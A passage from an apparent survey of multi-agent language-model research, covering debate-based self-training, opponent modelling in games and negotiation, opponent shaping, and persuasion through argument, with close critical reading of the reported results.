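| MACA, trained on preferences between pairs | The majority answer after debate | Majority reasoning over minority reasoning | 0 to +23.1 on MATH, over the untrained model |
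| Self-Debate | A known answer | Correct first answers and correct revisions | +1.3 to +3.6 on four mathematics tests, over verifiable rewards |

The seemingly small gains in the last row are measured against a much stronger baseline, separate copies of the same models trained on the same problems with verifiable rewards alone. The other two methods are compared with the untrained model, so any reinforcement learning on similar problems might have produced much of their improvement.

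Debate, Train, Evolve raised scores by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on grade-school word problems, but by only about 3 on the original problems and 3 on school science questions. One model lost 2.4 points on the original problems. Training on every question produced scores an average of 4.4 points higher than training only on questions where the copies had disagreed. The full set was larger and included easier questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debating, but it gives no sign that disagreement was especially instructive.

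MACA's largest gains depend on unusual test conditions. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens and compressed the models to 4 bits per weight. Llama-8B's score on grade-school word problems then rose from 57.9 to 77.4 with MACA training. But Wang and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 85.3 on such problems without further training, and Srivastava and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 81.7. So MACA probably taught the model, in part, to finish within the token limit. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Samanta and colleagues report that improvements remain without the limit or the compression.

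### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting works as a reward if the majority is usually right. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and each copy of the model independently chooses the correct one 60% of the time. The majority of three copies is then correct 64.8% of the time, and training on the result makes the model more accurate. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and training makes the mistake more frequent. In the treasure chest puzzle, if two of three copies subtract 35 twice, the vote rewards the wrong answer, 560.

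On hard problems, a model's majority answer is often wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with verifiable rewards and took a vote among five of its answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME. The vote was right 26.7% of the time, so an answer key for training built from these votes would have been wrong on nearly three-quarters of the problems.

Debate can make the answer key worse as well as better. Srivastava and colleagues found that copies of a model sometimes gave up a correct answer for another copy's confident mistake. With a small Qwen model, this happened in 28% of debates. They cut the average rate on GSM-Plus from 0.28 to 0.13 by requiring copies to find flaws in each other's reasoning and to add a new step before changing an answer.

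Training also raises agreement, whether or not the answers are right. After MACA training, the share of word problems on which all three copies of a small Qwen model agreed rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy rose too in this case, but a trainer without known answers could not have confirmed that. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify a model's existing biases.

They also used GRPO to train Llama-8B with either majority labels or known answers, then tested it in debate. Training with known answers led to a higher score on MATH (48.6 vs. 44.8) and a slightly lower one on word problems (83.2 vs. 84.2). This fits how majority voting works, because the model gets more of the word problems right to begin with, which makes the majority label more likely to be correct. However, two differences of this size are only weak support.

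### Reading a rival's answer or collecting more votes

A debate provides extra answers to vote on as well as the chance to read a rival's reasoning. To separate these, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared a vote among five first answers with a vote after the same five copies had read each other's work. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after one round of debate |
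|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verifiable rewards | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-Debate | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Verifiable rewards | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-Debate | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Verifiable rewards | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-Debate | 56.7 | 61.6 |

For models with ordinary training, reading the other answers made almost no difference, which agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that debate has no advantage over voting. After Self-Debate training, reading them added between 1.7 and 4.9 points. Using a rival's answer well therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn but mostly don't learn from ordinary training.

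A simple model of belief explains why. Let *p* be the probability that a copy gives the correct answer. If the other copies are on average as likely to be right as this one, then after a round of debate its expected value is

E[*p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ₋₁ + *δ* / (*S* + *C*)

*S* is the strength of the copy's existing belief and *C* is the weight of the new evidence. *δ* measures how much more the copy's own critique favours the correct answer than its current belief does. A copy that only counts how many others hold each view has *δ* = 0, so debate does not change its accuracy on average. A copy improves only if it can tell good reasoning from bad. Since *S* grows with every round, later rounds add less.

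The comparison still gives debate an advantage, because debate uses ten answers and the vote uses five. With a larger vote, among 32 answers on three of the tests and four answers on MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter Self-Debate model averaged 65.0, compared with 61.6 for debate. But the larger vote used far more answers than debate on the three harder tests, so this result doesn't settle which method is more efficient.

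Self-Debate also uses more computation per training step, but Liu, Chen and colleagues provide a nearly equal-compute test. Each step of ordinary training uses eight answers to each of 256 problems, or 2,048 answers. For the Qwen3 models, Self-Debate adds eight revisions for each of 128 problems, or 1,024 more answers. A run of 125 Self-Debate steps therefore uses about 384,000 answers, slightly fewer than the roughly 410,000 in 200 steps of ordinary training. This comparison ignores answers that the trainer discards and the longer prompts in debates.

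After this shorter run, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 55.8 in debate, compared with 52.9 for the model with ordinary training. But a vote on its first answers scored 51.8, compared with 52.8 for the ordinarily trained model. With roughly equal computation, the model became better at using a rival's answer but not at finding its own. The 1.3 points it gained when working alone after the full run may simply come from the additional training.

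Debate compares more favourably with voting in MACA. Samanta and colleagues trained models on preferences between majority and minority responses, taken either from independent answers or from the end of a debate. Averaged over four models, training on independent answers raised the MATH score of a model working alone by 2.4 points, while training on debate raised it by 13.3. On word problems, the gains were 9.1 and 13.3 points. But two rounds of debate among three copies produce six responses, while the vote used three. Second-round responses can also build on finished work, which may help them stay within the 256-token limit. A vote among six independent answers with no length limit would show how much of the difference comes from the exchange between copies.

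### Training again on the model's own debates

When Srivastava and colleagues used debate to improve models over repeated rounds, nearly all the benefit came in the first round, even though improved models might be expected to debate better and so improve further. In the second round, no model gained more than 0.8 points and several lost accuracy, with the smallest model losing 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. Generating the debates with less randomness reduced these losses.

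Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, saw the same pattern when they repeatedly trained one model on debate responses that matched the majority answer. Its accuracy on MATH levelled off after one round of training and then fell. They attribute this to a loss of variety, because the responses at the end of a debate tend to resemble each other, and a model trained on them produces even more similar responses next time.

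They instead train several models from the same starting point and keep them different. Three generators write first answers, and each learns only from its own answers that match the final majority. Three critics revise the answers in later rounds of debate, and learn from a mix of debates where they corrected a mistake and debates where they kept a right answer. Over five rounds of training, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral.

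These scores are for the whole group in debate. To get them, a user has to run six specialised models for every question.

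## Predicting an opponent in games and negotiation

The methods described so far change a model's weights to make it better in general. An agent can also study its current opponent without changing its weights, and if its predictions are right, it can score higher than a good general policy would. Several systems that do this win more often than the same models alone. But they also use much more computation, so a higher win rate doesn't prove that the agent predicts its opponent well.

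### What a safe policy gives up

An equal mix of moves in rock-paper-scissors is safe but gains nothing from an opponent's habits, and playing safe is even less useful in negotiation. Suppose an item costs a seller 43 to make and a buyer can pay up to 63. Any price in between benefits both, and without a deal both get nothing. The buyer can walk away, so no policy guarantees the seller more than zero. A seller who insists on 60 earns 17 from a buyer who accepts any profitable price, but nothing from one who refuses to go above 53. Against the second buyer, the seller should ask for 53 and earn 10.

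These costs and budgets come from experiments in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also proves that no single negotiation policy is best against every opponent. For any policy, it constructs an opponent that makes a deal only if the other side opens with the one message that the policy is least likely to send. With a million possible messages, the policy earns at most a millionth of what the right opening would have earned. This opponent is very artificial, and an agent that learns from experience would also struggle to guess the right message. A more practically relevant experiment prompted models to negotiate in seven styles, including cunning, desperate and fair-minded, and found that no style did best against all the others.

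### Fictitious play and its guarantee

In fictitious play, the player adapts by choosing the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves.

Suppose that in each episode the seller names a price while the buyer writes down the most it will pay, and both numbers then become public. Over ten episodes the buyer's limit was 50 twice, 55 five times and 60 three times. The seller compares three prices:

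- At 48 it would always sell, for an expected profit of 5.
- At 53 it would sell 80% of the time and earn 10 each time, for an expected profit of 8.
- At 58 it would sell 30% of the time and earn 15 each time, for an expected profit of 4.5.

In smooth fictitious play, the player adds a small random number to each move's expected reward before choosing the move with the highest total. Without this noise, an opponent who knows the rule could predict the player's next move and, in rock-paper-scissors, beat it every time.

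Smooth fictitious play limits a player's regret, which is the difference between what the best single fixed choice would have earned over *T* rounds and what the player earned. With suitable noise, expected regret grows no faster than a constant times √*T*, whatever the opponent does. If the constant were 1, expected regret would be at most 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the limit on average regret per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, the player's average reward therefore approaches the best possible.

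The guarantee is weaker against an opponent that changes, because it compares the player only with the best fixed choice. If the opponent alternates between rock and paper, always playing paper earns 0.5 per round and leaves no regret, although a player who spotted the pattern would earn 1.

The regret guarantee is also very weak for conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a bound that grows with √(*T* log *A*), where *T* is the number of episodes and *A* is the number of possible actions. For messages of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log *A* is about 1,150. Ignoring constant factors, the bound over 20 episodes is then about 150, but regret can't exceed 20 anyway if each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1.

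### Rehearsing against an imitation

Negotiators rarely repeat a message word for word, so there are no useful frequencies to count, and no agent can compare every possible reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues use language models to approximate both steps of fictitious play. Before each message, the agent does the following:

1. It brainstorms several strategies, usually five, and writes a candidate message for each.
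2. A second model reads the earlier episodes, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays its part. When unsure, it assumes the outcome that would be best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try things.
3. For each candidate, the agent and the imitation play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the candidate that earned the most in these rehearsals.

Simply giving a model the history achieved much less. Liu, Wang and colleagues had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate for 20 episodes, with prompts to reflect on past results and improve. In most of the 49 pairings of the seven styles, rewards changed little between the first five episodes and the last five.

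They then tested the full method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against Gemini-2.5-Flash in the sale described above and in a second game, where two agents traded resources they valued differently. The table gives the gain over each model's ordinary play, averaged over the three models and both roles or turn orders.

| How the agent chose its message | Sale | Resource trade |
|---|---|---|
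| A model judged the candidates without rehearsal | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| The agent imagined all the rehearsals in a single response | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Rehearsal against the imitation, without brainstorming | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Rehearsal against the imitation, with brainstorming | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The full method did best on average in both games, but the imitation explains only part of its lead. In the sale, removing the brainstorming lowered performance by 7.0 points, and replacing rehearsal with a model's judgment lowered it by 3.4. In the resource trade, the losses were 3.4 and 6.3 respectively. Brainstorming matters because a good forecast is of little use if all the candidates are similar. Each result comes from ten runs, so the individual figures are noisy.

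There is some direct evidence that the imitation learned about the opponent. As episodes accumulated, rehearsals against the imitation more often picked the same best candidate as rehearsals against the real opponent. The method also kept working when the seller's cost changed every episode, so the agent wasn't just remembering a good price.

However, the rehearsals use many more tokens than ordinary play. With Gemini, four candidates raised the reward by 12.1 points and used about 11 times as many tokens. Ten candidates used about 29 times as many and raised the reward only slightly more, by 12.7 points. Longer reasoning alone was unreliable and sometimes lowered the reward, which suggests that extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain. A stricter test would run the same number of rehearsals against an imitation based on a different opponent's history.

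### EMO: a separate model for each opponent

Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, present EMO, a system for games with several opponents, and test it on games including Who is the Undercover. Four of the five players receive the same word, such as "manga", and the fifth receives a similar one, such as "animation". Nobody knows who has the odd word, including the player who holds it. The players take turns describing their words and then vote someone out.

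EMO assigns a copy of GPT-4 to each opponent. After the opponent gives a description, its copy guesses the player's role and up to three possible words, criticises the guess and revises it. A central validator then checks the guesses against each other and the rules. If two copies each label their player as the undercover, for example, it triggers a revision. The agent reads a summary of the results before it speaks or votes.

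Yu and colleagues added EMO to five prompting methods and compared it with using a single model for all the opponents. Averaged over the five methods, the agent won 37.4% of games as a regular player with EMO and 31.8% with the single model. As the undercover, it won 43.4% with EMO and 39.4% with the single model. Each method played only 100 games per role, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but EMO did better in nine of the ten comparisons.

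EMO also made 55% more requests to GPT-4 than the single model did. In one comparison with nearly equal numbers of requests, EMO did worse. EMO with step-by-step reasoning made 5,391 requests and won 27% of games as a regular player and 15% as the undercover. The single opponent model with multi-agent debate made 5,364 requests and won 46% and 60% in those roles. At this number of requests, the extra computation was more useful for choosing the agent's own move than for modelling each opponent separately.

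The best evidence that EMO improves prediction comes from Avalon, another game of hidden roles. If the assassin's team loses the main game, the assassin can still win by identifying which player is Merlin. With EMO, the assassin's average accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, with gains for all five prompting methods. But the assassin makes this guess only in some games, and the percentages seem to come from few guesses (91.7%, for instance, is 11 out of 12). Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of extra requests without opponent models would have worked as well.

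### SOM: a graph of the opponent's reasoning

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent draw a graph of how its opponent seems to decide. In one of the games, five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. The graph starts with direct links from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's choice.

After each round, the model suggests why the opponent chose its number, and a second request turns the explanation into a chain of steps. One chain runs from last round's average to the opponent's estimate of the next average, and then to its choice. The program keeps the two most common intermediate steps. To predict the next choice, the model works through the resulting graph one step at a time, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about that opponent.

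SOM won 53% of rounds on average, compared with 45% for K-level reasoning and 35% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. K-level reasoning predicts what other players will do based on what those players expect. In a survival game where players bid for water, SOM lasted 7.8 rounds and K-level reasoning lasted 7.1.

Cao and colleagues also measured prediction error, the average gap between predicted and actual numbers as a percentage of the actual number. They added SOM's components one at a time, against opponents that used step-by-step reasoning:

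| Version of the agent | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 43.0% | 4% |
| Direct links only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With pruning of rare steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

Prediction and play improved together, but not in proportion. The direct links cut prediction error by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 15, while the intermediate steps cut the error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32. The intermediate steps may have helped the agent choose its own number as well as predict the others.

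The transfer experiment also suggests that predicting an opponent more accurately does not necessarily lead to more wins. When Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4o's finished graph and examples to Mixtral, a weaker model, Mixtral's prediction error fell from 95.6% to 65.2% and its win rate rose from 2% to 27%. GPT-4o without a graph predicted the same kind of opponent much more accurately, with an error of 43.0%, but won only 4% of rounds.

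Computation alone probably does not explain SOM's success. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, used nearly three times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning but won less often (22% versus 35%). SOM used about 36,000 tokens per game with a finished graph and 97,000 while building one, compared with 25,000 for K-level reasoning. Testing SOM with a graph of the same size but the wrong links would show how much of the gain depends on the graph's content.

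### Better play without better prediction

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know the exact probability of each of the opponent's moves and how it predicts the other player will move.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to choose good moves against a program that models how the other player learns. When it played as seeker, its average score over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3. Another version, trained to write out a strategy and a predicted move first, also played better, but its forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50% (mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052). In a game with two moves, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice, so a player can do well with poor probabilities.

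GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. It chose the better move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues supplied the true expectation. It chose worse when they shuffled these expectations between decisions, so the benefit depended on the expectations being correct, not just on having an extra number in the prompt.

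Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models are weak at turning predictions about an opponent into good moves. They tested three open models in repeated two-move games and used a simple linear formula to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. The best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random moves.

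The two studies used different opponents, which may explain why they seem to disagree about where models fail. Sobotka and colleagues used opponents that chose moves with fixed probabilities, which a model can estimate by counting. The hide-and-seek programs kept learning, so past frequencies were a less reliable guide. Liu, Wang and colleagues' agent picks the candidate move with the highest simulated reward, which avoids some of the difficulty of turning a forecast into a move but still requires a good forecast.

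### When the prediction is wrong

An opponent can deliberately create a misleading history. Suppose the buyer in the fictitious play example starts setting its limit at 50 in every episode. The seller keeps asking for 53 and sells nothing for seven episodes. By then, only 8 of the buyer's 17 past limits are high enough for a sale at 53, so the expected profit at that price is 4.7, and the seller drops to 48 to earn 5. The buyer has given up seven deals worth 10 each to it, but it now saves 5 per episode and breaks even after 14 more. The regret guarantee does not protect the seller, because it takes the buyer's limits as given.

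A forecast based on averages is also slow to adjust when an opponent changes strategy without intending to deceive. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their method against opponents that learned from past episodes, and it still came out ahead. But they didn't train an opponent to mislead the imitation, which would be a harder test.

Opponents may also be able to exploit the way language models handle long histories. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's internal activity represented the opponent's first and latest moves most clearly and the middle ones least clearly. The models' estimates also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. The researchers suggest that an opponent could cooperate at the start and end and betray the model in between, though they didn't try this.

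In simulated play, errors also add up over the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a candidate's expected reward is at most the sum of the imitation's errors at the opponent's remaining turns. If the imitation's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points at each of five turns, the expected reward can be wrong by up to 0.25.

They give the same sum as the most an agent can lose by trusting the imitation, but the loss can be nearly twice as large. Suppose the real buyer accepts offer A 60% of the time and offer B 40% of the time, and either sale is worth 1. An imitation that estimates 49% for A and 51% for B is off by 11 points on each, but it leads the agent to choose B, which lowers the chance of a sale by 20 points. An agent that compares several candidates also tends to pick those the imitation overrates, and the instruction to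 be optimistic when unsure may make this worse.

Exploiting one opponent can leave an agent vulnerable to another. After reinforcement learning, one of Xie and colleagues' models scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against a program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. Against GPT-5.4 it scored −8.6 and −17.5, although choosing at random would have averaged zero. In a zero-sum game, an agent should therefore depart from equilibrium play only as far as its evidence about the opponent justifies. In negotiation, the safe policy guarantees so little that an agent has more reason to risk departing from it.

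### Influencing what the opponent learns

The deceptive buyer not only predicts the seller but also changes what the seller learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The regret formula does not account for this influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent that copies the player's last move, always cooperating earns 3 per round. The formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it values defection at 4 per round, although the opponent would soon start defecting too and reduce this to 1.

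In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to influence how another copy learns. The second copy updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds and treats its opponent as part of the environment. The first copy, the shaper, updates only after five episodes and is trained to maximise its total reward over all of them. It also receives a count of the outcomes so far. It can therefore learn to give up reward early if this changes the opponent's later behaviour in its favour.

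These are the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The most striking result is in the prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent learned to keep cooperating for almost no reward, even though it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

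Extra information alone doesn't explain this. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes within each episode, both players still ended up defecting. The matching pennies result is harder to interpret because the shaper's learning rate was more than twice its opponent's, so it might just have learned its opponent's pattern of play first.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt the stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its opponent to the stag. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation, both players learned to cooperate, and the opponent's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

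All these games have only two moves, and the players can't talk to each other. The opponent also keeps training on whatever the shaper does. A model with fixed weights could not be influenced this way, though an opponent could still mislead it through the history in its prompt.

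## Learning from an opponent's choice of arguments

When a buyer refuses to pay 53, the seller learns only that the price is too high. If the buyer adds that another shop charges 50, the seller also learns why, and can reply that the other shop doesn't deliver. An argument gives an opponent more information than a price or a poker bet does. Researchers have built several systems that try to use this information, and most improve with practice, but it is much harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the opponent's arguments.

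### What an argument reveals

In the treasure chest puzzle, an opponent that answers 560 has made a mistake somewhere. Suppose it explains that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies, minus 35, which makes 245. This shows that it believes the 35 applies to the emeralds too. It also doubles 140 without defending that number, which shows that it takes the number of rubies for granted, so nobody needs to argue about it. If the opponent adds that the puzzle mentions the 35 only once to save space, it probably expects the objection that the 35 applies only to rubies.

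These inferences can be wrong. A debater instructed to defend 560 may make an argument that it would otherwise reject. If it never uses a particular argument, it may be unable to produce that argument, or it may be saving it for later.

### When the best opening depends on the opponent

Researchers in formal argumentation represent a debate as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them. In the standard version, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, the graph records only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, and can still stand if other arguments defeat all its attackers.

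In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues give the example of two agents who disagree about dinner. The first agent suggests an Indian restaurant because a chef recommended it in the newspaper. The second agent objects that a single chef's opinion isn't trustworthy. The first replies that this chef won a national award, which defeats the objection, so the recommendation stands again. The second then says that Indian food is too oily to be healthy, and the first answers that it is made from natural ingredients.

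Now suppose Ann wants to persuade Ben to go to the restaurant and has time for only one argument. She can mention the chef's recommendation or say the food is healthy. Ben will agree unless he has a counterargument. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that he distrusts a single chef's opinion and a 50% chance that he considers the food too oily. The recommendation would then work 20% of the time and the health argument 50%, so she should talk about health. If Ben mentions that he is avoiding fat, Ann might raise her second estimate to 90%. The health argument would then work only 10% of the time, so the recommendation would be the better choice.

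Even a perfect model of what Ben thinks would raise Ann's chance of success only from 50% to 60%. By her original estimates, and assuming that his two opinions are independent, he has both counterarguments 40% of the time, and then neither opening works. If she had mixed up the two estimates, she would choose the recommendation and her chance would fall to 20%.

Ann could also reach 60% without any model of Ben by trying both arguments in turn. An opponent model is useful mainly when time is short or when a bad argument does damage. Tanja Daub, in a thesis abstract in *The Second Summer School on Argumentation* (collected by Gaggl and Thimm, 2016), points out that speakers can hurt their own position by raising something the opponent can use. For example, Ben might not have thought about oil until Ann called the food healthy.

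### Estimating what the opponent knows

Hadjinikolis and colleagues estimate what an opponent knows from what other opponents said in earlier debates. If ten earlier opponents cited the chef's recommendation and seven of them went on to defend it with the award, the next opponent who cites the recommendation is estimated to have a 70% chance of knowing about the award. If the opponent also uses another argument that is linked to knowing about the award with a probability of 40%, the combined estimate is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82. This calculation treats the two arguments as independent evidence, and the method assumes that people believe what they say. It also needs many past debates, because after one debate every estimate of this kind is 100%.

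During a conversation, an agent can also update its model of the person it is arguing with. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) gives an example with four possible sets of beliefs, each with a probability of 25%. When the person makes an argument, the agent raises the probability of the sets that support its premises, with a larger increase if the argument is more certain. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) defines an argument's certainty as the total probability of the possible worlds in which its premises are true.

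A persuader can also learn from an argument that fails. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, describe a persuader that keeps a list of belief sets the listener might have. It adds each belief it asserts to every set, and if the listener remains unconvinced, it deletes the sets that would have led the listener to agree. It gives up once no remaining set gives it a chance of convincing the listener. If the listener is honest and its true beliefs are on the list at the start, the persuader never deletes them.

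However, a wrong list can make the persuader give up too early. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the listener believes only *b*, and will accept the conclusion if it believes exactly *a*, *b* and *c*, or exactly *b*, *c* and *d*. The persuader wrongly assumes that the listener starts out believing either *a* and *b* or *a* and *c*. It asserts *b* and then *c*, rules out the last possibility on its list and gives up. If it had ignored its model and then asserted *a*, it would have won. But asserting everything can also fail. A persuader that asserted *a*, *d*, *c*, *e* and *b* in that order failed because adding *d* kept the listener from believing exactly *a*, *b* and *c*.

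One remedy is to let the opponent model represent uncertainty. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, found that agents with such models did better in dialogues. The calculations grow quickly, though. Daub notes that methods for finding good strategies could handle only about 10 arguments at the time, and that a simpler planning method had reached 15.

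### An experiment with people

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested an opponent model on people. Their chatbot argued against each participant's view on whether British universities should stop charging £9,000 tuition fees. Participants chose their counterarguments from a menu, so the chatbot didn't have to interpret free text.

The chatbot used other people's ratings to estimate how strongly a participant would believe each argument. It also used a short personality test and some personal details to predict which concerns, such as student finances or fairness, mattered most to the participant. Before each reply, it ran 1,000 simulations of how the dialogue might continue and picked the arguments that did best on belief and concerns combined. A control chatbot chose at random among the arguments that attacked something the participant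 had just said.

Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation:

| | Tailored chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in opinion | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's side | 52% | 49% |
| Moved away from it | 41% | 37% |

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the tailored chatbot was better because its effect was statistically significant and the random chatbot's was not, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The averages differ by only 0.023 points, while individual opinions moved by about 0.3 points in either direction, so chance could easily explain the difference. They themselves describe the gains as modest.

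The chatbot also learned little from what people argued. Its model came mostly from the questionnaire and other people's ratings, and both chatbots had access to the participant's chosen counterarguments.

### Predicting a listener's objections

Language models can write their own arguments, so they don't need a menu. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to persuade another language model of controversial claims. A conversation works like this:

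1. The persuader lists reasons that someone might have for rejecting the claim, and three of them go into its prompt.
2. A small separate network reads the conversation and predicts how far the listener agrees with each reason.
3. The persuader reads these predictions, plans in private and writes an argument.
4. The listener replies, then rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim. A program combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1.
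5. The persuader's main reward is the change in this score as a share of the largest change possible in that direction.

In one example, the persuader argues against having a US vice president. The three likely objections are that the vice president takes over if the president dies, breaks ties in the Senate and represents the country abroad. The network rates the listener's agreement with these points at 7, 4 and 8 out of 8, respectively, so the tie-breaking role looks like the easiest point to dispute.

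The reward for the same gain is larger when the listener already mostly agrees. Raising the score from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 gives 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.

Han and colleagues trained the persuader on 18,200 claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the only listener. They compared it with the untrained model, a model trained on the same rewards without the list of objections or the predictions, and several larger models. The table shows how far each persuader moved the listener in three turns, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over claims from three sources:

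| Listener | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | ToMAP | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 16.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 31.4 |

Across the three listeners, ToMAP averaged 17.5, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 17.0 and well ahead of GPT-4o at 12.5. This is impressive for such a small model, but ToMAP's lead comes from the listener it trained with. With Llama as the listener, it did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and with Phi-4 it barely improved on the untrained model. Training against one fixed listener seems to risk overfitting in the same way as training against one fixed opponent in a game.

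Han and colleagues also changed what the persuader knew about the Qwen listener's attitudes:

| Information about the listener | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning alone) | 12.0 |
| Likely objections, without attitudes | 11.9 |
| Likely objections, with random attitudes during the test | 17.8 |
| Likely objections, with predicted attitudes (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Likely objections, with the listener's actual attitudes | 19.1 |

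The third row suggests that the attitude predictions are not crucial, although the ToMAP paper concludes that they are. The persuader in that row has the same weights as ToMAP and differs only in receiving random attitudes during the test, yet it keeps about four-fifths of ToMAP's lead over reinforcement learning alone. Knowing what this particular listener thinks therefore adds only about 1.4 points. The predictions are exactly right about 60% of the time, but replacing them with the listener's actual attitudes made no difference on average.

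The information about attitudes may have been more useful during training, perhaps because it taught the persuader to address objections one at a time. Chance could also explain part of the result, since the versions in the first two rows came from separate training runs. Training another persuader on random attitudes from the start would help distinguish these explanations.

The persuader writes the list of likely objections from its own general knowledge rather than learning it from the listener. This works reasonably well because different language models tend to give similar reasons for the same view. But the list alone added no benefit to reinforcement learning.

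### Remembering an opponent's arguments

An agent can also store its opponents' best arguments. In *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), two lawyer agents argued 1,000 simulated civil cases based on real complaints and defence statements from Chinese courts. All the agents, including the judge, used GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights, so the lawyers improved only by adding to three stores of notes, on statutes, debating experience and past cases.

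Each case follows this loop:

1. The lawyers receive a complaint and a defence statement, with the roles assigned at random.
2. Before speaking, a lawyer decides which of its stores to search, retrieves relevant notes and writes its argument.
3. After several rounds, the judge gives a verdict.
4. Each lawyer extracts the laws that came up in the trial, and adds others that might have been relevant.
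5. It notes what it did well or badly, then reviews the opponent's choice of laws, logic and style for lessons.
6. It summarises the case with keywords and possible responses, merges the new notes with the old ones and starts the next case.

The lawyers that had completed 1,000 cases then took a test of 124 multiple-choice questions about what to say in a courtroom. Chen and colleagues compared them with the same model without notes, and with a version that could search the case database but had not practised:

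| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini with case search | 72 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini after 1,000 trials | 80 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 66.1% |

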